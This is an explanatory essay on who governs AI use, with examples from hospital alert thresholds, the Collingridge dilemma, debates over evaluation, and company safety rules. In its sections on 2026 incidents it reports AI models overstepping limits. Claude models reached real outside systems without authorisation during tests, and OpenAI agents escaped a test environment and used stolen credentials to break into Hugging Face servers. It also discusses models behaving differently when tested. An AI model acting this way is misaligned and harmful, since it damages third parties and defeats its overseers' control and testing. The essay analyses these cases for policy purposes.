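# Who decides how AI is used: from technical questions to public governance in health, finance, education and national security

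## How deployment changes the questions asked about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that work out, from the data they receive, how to produce an output such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. Researchers have built such systems since the 1950s, and for most of that time the main question was whether they worked, such as whether a program could read handwriting or find a tumour in a scan. Once hospitals, banks, schools and armed forces began using AI every day, people also began to ask who may use it, for what purposes, under whose rules, and who is responsible if it causes harm.

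A *technical question* is about what a system does, and measurement can in principle answer it. A *governance question* is about who may decide on a system's use, by what rules, and who is accountable for the result. This rough distinction is enough to show what changes with deployment, though the line blurs in places and some scholars deny that technical and social questions were ever separate. *Deployment* means using a system on real people's cases rather than testing it. When a model reads old scans in a laboratory, its errors don't hurt anyone.

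The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model. The *deployer* is the organisation, such as a hospital, bank, school or ministry, that uses the model in its work. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use the word "provider" for the developer and count as a deployer anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority outside private life. One organisation can be both, as when a hospital builds a model and uses it under its own name. The distinction matters most for a *general-purpose model*, which can be used for many purposes in many sectors. The developer of a single-purpose tool states what it is for, but the deployer of a general-purpose model chooses the purpose and may choose one that the developer never tested.

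The person affected by an AI system is usually neither its developer nor its deployer. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the law's articles) states that, depending on the system, its use may affect people other than the deployer (*Recital 13 Deployer*, ai-act-law.eu). A patient whom a hospital's model scores as low-risk did not choose the model and may not know that it exists.

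### One alert, two settings

Suppose a hospital runs a model over the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous infection. The model gives each patient a risk score, and a nurse gets an alert whenever a score passes a threshold. Somebody has to set that threshold. The engineers test a low one and a high one and report the results.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Infections caught | 40 | 30 |
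| Infections missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Alerts in all | 135 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 61% |
| Mistakes in all (missed plus false) | 105 | 39 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 10 more infections and raises 76 more false alarms, or 7.6 for each extra infection caught. Engineers can report these figures, but whether the change is worth making depends on how many false alarms a person would accept to catch one more infection. Someone who would accept 16 should want the hospital to use the low threshold, and someone who would accept only 5 should want the high one, even if they agree on every number in the table.

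It is tempting to escape by picking whichever setting makes the fewest mistakes. That rule selects the high threshold, 39 mistakes against 105. But the rule has a value judgement inside it, namely that a missed infection and a false alarm are equally bad, and hardly anyone believes that. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, make this point about clinical models generally and work it through for a model called ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If the model's risk estimates are accurate, and a correct "no action" costs nothing, the best threshold is

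threshold = harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + benefit of a true positive)

They put the harm of a false positive at 5, because about 5% of women who have unnecessary surgery suffer serious complications. They put the benefit of a true positive at 80, because severe illness or death follows about 95% of missed cancers and 15% of detected ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 85, or about 6%. Minimising the number of errors in the same data would give a threshold of 31%. At 6% the model detects 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the women without cancer; at 31% the figures are 88% and 85%. The lower threshold therefore catches ten more cancers in every hundred, but measuring the model's accuracy can't settle which threshold to use.

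The choice still isn't arbitrary, because the hospital can find out how many of the 10 extra patients would have got much worse before a doctor noticed, and whether a typical false alarm leads to a blood test or a course of unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital ought to ask these technical questions first. The answers vary from place to place. Wynants and colleagues point out that a false positive does more damage where waiting lists are long, because it delays someone who does need care. Once the harms have been measured, someone still has to weigh them against each other. Wynants and colleagues add that physicians tend to do this differently from patients, whose views in their opinion matter more. If that is right, the number depends partly on who does the weighing.

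### Who chooses, and who answers

Several groups could set the threshold. The developer could fix it before release. The hospital's managers could set it with staffing in mind, or leave it to the clinicians on the ward. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a children's hospital in Toronto leaves it to the clinicians. A panel of patients could have a say, as could a *sector regulator*, a public body that oversees one field, such as medicines or banking, whatever technology people use in it. A legislature could also pass a law.

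The question of which of them ought to decide is about *legitimacy*, the right to decide for others, which is different from being likely to decide well. A specialist in infectious disease would probably set a better threshold than the town council would, but that doesn't give her the right to impose it on the town. Social scientists often use the word differently. In the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Philosophers more often mean an actual right to rule, and they use "de facto authority" for someone whom people obey, with or without that right. A software supplier has something close to de facto authority over patients if no hospital ever changes its default threshold.

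Philosophers disagree about how far competence gives someone the right to decide. Joseph Raz held that a person normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by judging for yourself. On that account, a specialist's skill counts towards her right to decide. John Locke instead based authority on the consent of the governed, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau based it on laws with a democratic justification. On either of those views, even an excellent threshold is flawed if it was set by someone without the authority to set it.

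Even a legitimate decision-maker may need limits. *Checks and balances* allow the legislature, executive, courts and levels of government to each limit the others. Annenberg Classroom's *Checks and Balances*, an American civics resource, explains that the framers of the US Constitution set the ambitions of one branch against those of the others so that no part of government could become all-powerful. For the alert, a legislature might write the law on patient safety, a health ministry might apply it, and a court might hear the family of a patient who died.

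That family would raise the other half of the governance question, which is who is responsible for the harm. Ten of the 20 patients the hospital misses at the high threshold would have set off an alert at the low one. If one of the ten dies, the relatives could blame the developer for the score, the hospital for the setting, or the doctor for taking the absence of an alert as reassurance. An investigator can reconstruct the score and the setting to the minute, but who must pay, apologise or lose a licence depends on what rules, if any, somebody made beforehand.

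### Questions one can put to science that science cannot answer

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" when people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. He supported nuclear power and was writing during public disputes over reactor safety, in which he thought both sides claimed to know more than they did.

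His best example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, near the yearly limit then in force, might raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Checking this directly at the usual 95% level of confidence would take about 8 billion mice. The question is factual, but the experiment would cost so much that nobody will ever run it. Other questions are hard to answer because people vary. Social scientists can often predict how a large group will behave on average, but much less often what a given person will do. Still other questions are about what is valuable, which no experiment can settle.

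The hospital alert contains all of these. Whether catching 10 more infections is worth 76 more false alarms is a question of value. Whether a particular patient would have lived if the alert had gone off is hard to answer because individuals vary, though the answer matters to the family and to any court. If the extra antibiotics killed one patient in several hundred thousand, that would be a fact, but a single hospital could treat patients for decades without detecting it. The counts in the table, however, are ordinary science. The questions of who should choose the threshold and who should answer for a death hardly fit Weinberg's term, since few people would consider them scientific questions in the first place, so governance questions and trans-scientific questions overlap only partly.

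Weinberg uses the concept loosely, introducing trans-scientific questions as questions of fact and then including value judgements among them. A correspondent in the journal *Minerva*, in a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, made a related complaint that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters in practice because the second group can shrink. Weinberg himself described how the quarrel over permissible radiation from reactors eased once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the original limit. If a better model caught 49 of the 50 infections with three false alarms, the argument over thresholds would mostly go away too, but people would still have to decide who is accountable for the patient it missed.

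He also proposed that scientists use their own methods to settle the questions science can answer. He favoured formal hearings, at which opposing experts face questions, when the facts are uncertain and experts disagree. Disagreements over values, he thought, have to be decided politically. He considered it the scientist's most important duty to say where the science ends, and admitted that this is hard for people with a position to maintain. An engineer who gives the hospital a single "optimal" threshold without explaining the trade-offs behind it has failed in that duty, probably without noticing.

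### The Collingridge dilemma

Deciding who should control a technology also raises the question of when. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the timing is nearly always bad. Early on, when a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, as recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. By the late twentieth century, everybody could see the damage, but cars were everywhere.

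The dilemma rests on two premises. The *foresight premise* is that people cannot know a technology's harmful effects early. The *entrenchment premise* is that they cannot easily change the technology late, because by then much else depends on it. If either premise is false in a given case, the dilemma does not arise.

The foresight premise is too strong as a general rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing environmental and safety hazards, finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new factory process still gives off known chemicals, and regulators can predict their effects without understanding the process. Croy objects that prediction comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. The hospital alert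 is closer to the electric car, because doctors have long known what happens when they miss an infection or treat one that isn't there.

The risks of general-purpose models seem harder to foresee than those of narrow tools. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among loosely defined technologies whose dangers depend heavily on how people later use them, and ranks these among the hardest to manage. The legal scholar G'sell observed in 2024, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), that many risks of generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) came to light only after wide deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in computer security, but the evidence for others still comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Slow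 effects may be the hardest to foresee. In Partnership on AI's *Four Experts on the Questions We Should Be Asking About AI* (2026), the philosopher David Danks complains that testing and governance concentrate on a system's first uses and neglect how people change over years of living with it. So the premise that harms are hard to foresee before deployment looks weak for a narrow tool in a well-understood setting, but fairly strong for a general-purpose model over a decade.

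The premise that entrenched technologies are hard to control also has a mixed record. Governments cleaned up car exhausts after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Civil aviation became very safe even though the world economy depends on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this partly to standard designs and a limited number of competent operators, which allow precautions to become routine. Late control is harder when use is scattered among millions of people, and chatbots are closer to that case than to aviation.

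A recent episode tests this premise directly. In February 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk and began removing its products. Claude was by then part of several military systems, including a data platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. Because it was so embedded, the department missed its target of finishing by the end of August, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing the BBC. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration of the classified work, and by early October the department had stopped using Claude. Eight months is slow, and the removal was surely expensive, but it was feasible, at least for one of the richest customers in the world with a firm order from the top.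 However, the department only changed suppliers, expanding its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the meantime. Nobody seems to have proposed that it give up this kind of AI, which is arguably the sort of entrenchment Collingridge had in mind.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not claim the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy replies that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which is what Collingridge said people lack. The reply seems right, but it damages the theory more than the advice, since some forecast is nearly always available. In the hospital's case, a technician can change the threshold in minutes, but discovering that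 it is wrong is much harder because a missed infection sets off no alarm. Unless somebody has the job of going back through the records, the mistake can last for years.

### Who already holds authority

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, contrasts AI with space travel and the early internet because AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing authorities already cover.

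Health regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, decide whether many medical products, including some software, can be sold. Licensing bodies oversee doctors, and hospitals choose what to buy and how to use it. AI raises the question of how much approval before sale can cover, because a hospital can later change the software's decision threshold and a developer can update the model.

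Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank generally hold a bank responsible for its decisions, whether or not it wrote the software behind them. That arrangement assumes the bank understands its tools, but a bank that rents a general-purpose model may be unable to inspect it, and many of its competitors may be renting the same one.

Authority in education is more scattered. Ministries or states set the curriculum, districts and schools buy materials, and teachers decide much of what happens in the classroom. In most countries, no regulator tests teaching software the way drug regulators test medicines. Pupils can also use chatbots at home, so it is unclear whether any of these authorities controls pupils' use of AI.

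In a democracy, the armed forces answer to an elected government, the legislature controls the money, and courts can review the government's actions. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to shut the company out of military contracts, as reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The open question is whether a private supplier may set terms for a government's lawful use of its product.

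## Whether the technical questions are settled enough to move on

A hospital that sets the threshold for an infection alert can at least measure the effect of each setting. People disagree about whether anyone can do the same for today's general-purpose models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that institutions already have most of the tools they need and should use them now. Many professional testers of AI models think the engineering is too unfinished for that. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors doubt that anyone could finish the technical part separately.

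### The case that adoption sets the pace

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep control of, and because they think its effects will probably arrive the way those of earlier technologies did. They still consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

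They divide that arrival into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Factory owners, for example, saw little gain from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

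Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits are even tighter where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave outside its tests. For everyday use, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are too old to show the current pace of adoption, but they do show that many people can use a tool without relying on it much.

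If adoption is slow, there is time to build controls. The two most discussed are training a model to behave well and having a person approve its every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from training as a defence against misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They think human approval turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to cheaper, less safe systems. They put more trust in controls between these two, none of which requires a complete account of how the model works. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and operators can monitor it and step in. Engineers can build in fail-safes, make the system's actions reversible, or give it access only to what its task requires, a rule known in computer security as "least privilege".

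Their general policy is *resilience*, which means preparing in advance so that harm does less damage. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and require companies to report incidents. They prefer this to judging risks before deployment, which they consider too hard for AI. They also prefer it to "nonproliferation", which means restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because one weakness would then affect everyone who depended on the same few models. They admit that some of what they recommend, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

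In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to shape them. They were also responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Alexander thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself in this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor think little does, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the software, where a better design cannot remove them. They added that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement.

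That last remark now looks weaker than the rest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The causal claim may still hold, but AI developers also adopt AI themselves, and they seem to do it quickly.

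### What evaluators cannot yet verify

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, takes the opposing view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a developer's test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety, because companies make claims too vague to confirm or refute. She wants much more evidence published first, so that outside scientists can disagree with the evaluators.

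METR's October 2026 review illustrates her point. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

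So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters because a reassurance based on limited capability holds only while those limits last, and evaluators are finding the limits harder to identify. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do, because it had too few hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it.

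The developer has the same trouble. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had judged the model's capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, pointed out that by August the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to be informative. It also noted that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, which the company had failed to notice earlier.

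Outsiders also face limits on access. The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions mostly didn't matter to the conclusions, but the companies took part by choice. A public body with the power to demand documents wouldn't depend on their goodwill, so the evaluators' complaint that the science is immature is also partly an argument for stronger institutions now.

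### The testing incidents of 2026

The doubts about measurement gained a concrete example in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

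Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the batch containing the fourth case, an incident from January. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering records for METR, so the outside review led to the discovery before the reviewers had started work. By then, the company had gone at least half a year without knowing that one of its models had broken into someone's system. It went on to search some 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

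In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, because the institute was testing hacking ability with the usual safeguards off.

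People disagreed about what kind of failure this was. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But it had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in reply that the company could have handled it better (both reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Legislators had little means of checking the letter when it arrived.

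These incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risk in deployment, but these models harmed outsiders while still in testing. Their practical advice holds up fairly well, however. A test machine with no route to the internet could not have reached anybody, however the model behaved, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. But two organisations with unusual expertise, one of them public, had either not taken that precaution or got it wrong, and a hospital or school district would probably do no better.

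### Systems that pass their tests and fail in their setting

Computer scientists usually work by *abstraction*, which means treating a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring most of what surrounds it. In 2019, researchers were designing machine learning that would treat groups of people fairly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, published that year by Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, argued that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of the people, rules and software together, and nobody can establish it by examining the box alone.

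"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps. The *framing trap* is to define the system too narrowly. A developer may show that a risk score treats two groups of defendants equally, but if judges follow the score for some defendants and override it for others, the result may no longer be equal. Developers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool built for one setting into another, and into the *formalism trap* when they assume that a formula captures a contested idea such as fairness. The *ripple effect trap* is to forget that a new tool changes how the people around it behave. The *solutionism trap* is to overlook that the best answer may not involve technology.

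Epic, an American company that makes hospital record software, built a sepsis alert that looked accurate in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the infections it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a technical error that better auditing will catch. On a reading closer to Selbst's, the developers mistook a doctor's judgement for a fact about the patient, and someone who had spent a week on the ward might have seen the problem without any statistics.

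Both readings support testing the tool where people will use it, but they differ on whether that testing ever ends. If nurses start ignoring an alert after many false alarms, more patients may die even though the alert's technical accuracy hasn't changed, and a test from the first month won't show this. Selbst and his co-authors seem right about this, but they give no rule for when to stop testing, and a hospital has to decide at some point whether to switch the tool on.

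The framing trap comes from a paper about fairness, but it also fits the incidents of 2026. The testers thought they were measuring a model in a sealed network, when the model was actually on the open internet and had been given a false description of where it was. The setting was only part of the fault, since a better-behaved model would have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real.

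### Governing what nobody can fully measure

The disagreement is about whether an institution can govern a system whose behaviour it cannot fully measure. In a sense, institutions routinely do. Drug regulators allow the sale of paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the usual rule, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of people). If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 of them could have the reaction. Regulators therefore collect reports after sale and withdraw a drug when they have to. This works because the tablet in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the one in the trial and stays the same for years, so evidence about it accumulates.

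The problem is harder with aircraft. Aviation authorities want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so nobody tests for that failure rate directly. Instead, engineers study how each part fails, duplicate the critical parts so that a single failure isn't fatal, and investigate every crash.

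General-purpose models lack many of the features that make these methods work. Developers replace them every few months, so last year's safety record describes a different product. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, which makes a second copy a poor backup for the first. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report and concedes that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than it believes. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a tablet acts on the body the same way whether or not it is being tested.

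Institutions can limit what a system is able to do even if they can't predict what it will do. The hospital alert, for example, can only page a nurse. Its errors may be serious, but they are of a known kind, so the hospital can govern it with an imperfect estimate of how often they happen. An AI agent with access to a company's email, code and bank account is harder to govern, because the access that makes it useful also makes its failures hard to limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to have the stronger argument about narrow tools, and the evaluators about agents with wide access, at least until somebody can measure such agents better or make them useful with less access.

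### How fast capabilities, adoption and rules move

METR's figures suggest that regulators who start with poor measurements will find it difficult to catch up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend holds, time horizons will grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to a law in force in August 2024, and many of its duties start later still. American states move faster. Narayanan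 and Kapoor count 700 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024 alone, dozens of which passed.

But a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, as a main author of the original study explained in a note on its limitations that METR (2026) published in January. The author added that people overstate the precision of the numbers. A system that succeeds half the time is also useless for most of what a hospital does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised the older tasks because about 34% of the collection they came from had public solutions, which models had probably seen in training. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot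 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the 3.6 months, because it describes invention and their argument is about adoption. Their argument looks weaker for customers who have already adopted AI. A bank that spent two years connecting a general-purpose model to its systems gets the supplier's next model as an update. Slow adoption therefore protects society the first time but much less after that, which is Collingridge's problem of late control, with the added difficulty that the technology keeps changing. The US military, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their argument, had built Claude so deeply into its systems that it missed its own deadline for removing the model.

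### What would settle the matter

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no case of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they called the adoption rate a key metric to track. Their case for patience would be much weaker if courts or hospitals began letting general-purpose models make serious decisions within a year or so of each release.

The evaluators' position is testable too. Before a release, a developer could publish the rate at which it expects the model to take serious unauthorised actions, and an outside body could count those actions afterwards. If the forecasts stayed close to the counts over several generations of models, it would be hard to maintain that nobody can verify anything. Evaluators could also hide a known fault in a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it. If the auditors usually miss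 it, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no such faults.

To test Selbst's claim, researchers would compare a tool's results in the laboratory with its results at each hospital or school over years. If retesting on site eliminated the difference and it did not return, the technical part would be separable after all, at least for narrow tools. Researchers already know how to do most of this, but they lack the records. Developers and deployers hold those records and mostly decide for themselves whether to share them.

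## The view that companies and their customers should decide

Some people think it is roughly right that developers and deployers already make most of the decisions about AI. They hold one of two views, which sometimes conflict. The first is that developers should set the limits because they understand their systems best. The second is that customers should be free to use what they like, and courts should deal with any harm afterwards.

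### What developers know and how fast they can act

Most of the expertise is inside companies. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University figure. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites this figure while arguing for more public say. The people who trained a model have watched it fail in testing, hold the records, and can change it. A new regulator would have to hire some of those people or ask the company.

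Companies can also act within days. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. It paused again in September after another escape. Congress had still passed no law on AI by October, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and it could hardly have passed one between July and the first pause.

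The episode also counts against leaving the matter to developers. The first pause didn't prevent the second escape, and OpenAI alone decided that two weeks was long enough. Developers know their systems best, which is a good reason to consult them and to let them switch a system off in an emergency, but a weaker reason to let them decide when to switch it back on.

### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has made the best-known case for leaving the choice to innovators and their customers. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that inventors should generally not need officials' approval before they release something new. He writes that experiments with technology "should generally be permitted by default", and that anyone who wants to stop one should have to show why. He contrasts this with the *precautionary principle*, under which the inventor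 must first prove that the invention will do no harm.

Thierer's main argument is that nobody can work out in advance which uses of a technology will turn out well. People have to find out by trial and error, so a rule that prevents errors also keeps them from discovering good uses. This loss is easy to overlook, because people don't miss a product that never existed. One of his examples is 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company to stop marketing the test's health information, and later allowed it to offer only some of that information. Thierer also thinks critics underrate how well people adapt to new technology.

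Thierer relies on existing law to deal with harm that does occur. Someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker, and a customer can hold a company to its promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A firm doesn't have to ask permission to sell a dangerous product, but it has to pay for the damage if it loses in court. If lawmakers still want regulation, he prefers disclosure requirements to restrictions on what companies sell, and he wants officials to estimate the costs and benefits first.

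Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he mentions uranium and bazookas. By these tests, a chatbot that gives pupils poor feedback on essays clearly doesn't warrant precaution. The tests work less well for the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system. That would be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible, but experts disagree about whether it is probable or near. Thierer would use cost-benefit analysis here, but that requires a probability, which evaluators don't yet know how to measure.

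Thierer also has a moral argument. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom". This amounts to saying that the right to decide comes from the consent of the person using the product. That works well for an adult who pays for a chatbot and uses it at home, but badly for anyone affected who hasn't consented. That includes the hospital patient, since only the hospital consented as the customer, and Hugging Face.

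The two views also conflict. If a developer decides what its model may be used for, customers still need permission, but from a company instead of an official. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar complaint. In *Altman*, a Swedish news report, Malmén (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that one laboratory in San Francisco should hold the technology, prevent anything bad from happening and hand out the benefits.

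### How company rules work

A large developer typically controls a new model in four ways, beginning before anyone outside can use it.

The first is a *safety framework*, a published document in which the company names dangerous abilities in advance and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. One such ability is giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Staff test each new model for this ability, and if the model reaches the threshold set for it, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards before release.

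Next, the developer trains limits into the model by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. Many companies also add separate filters that check both the request and the answer. In a *staged release*, the company then gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, releasing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November.

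Finally, customers agree to a *usage policy*, the contract terms that restrict what they may do with the model. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, education and credit without human review. Under Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, a business that uses Claude to advise the public on health or finance must have a qualified professional check the advice first, and must disclose the use of AI. Developers look for violations with automated monitoring and can close an account, but they can't easily tell whether a professional in a busy clinic reads the advice before approving it.

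| Company rule | What an outsider can check | How the company can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The text, and whether a report appeared; rarely the tests behind it | Alone, but in California it must publish the change and its reasons |
| Trained limits | How the model answers the requests the outsider tries | Alone, in any update, often without notice |
| Staged release | Who has access, if the company announces it | Alone, at any time |
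| Usage policy | The text; rarely how often the company enforces it | Alone, by issuing new terms |

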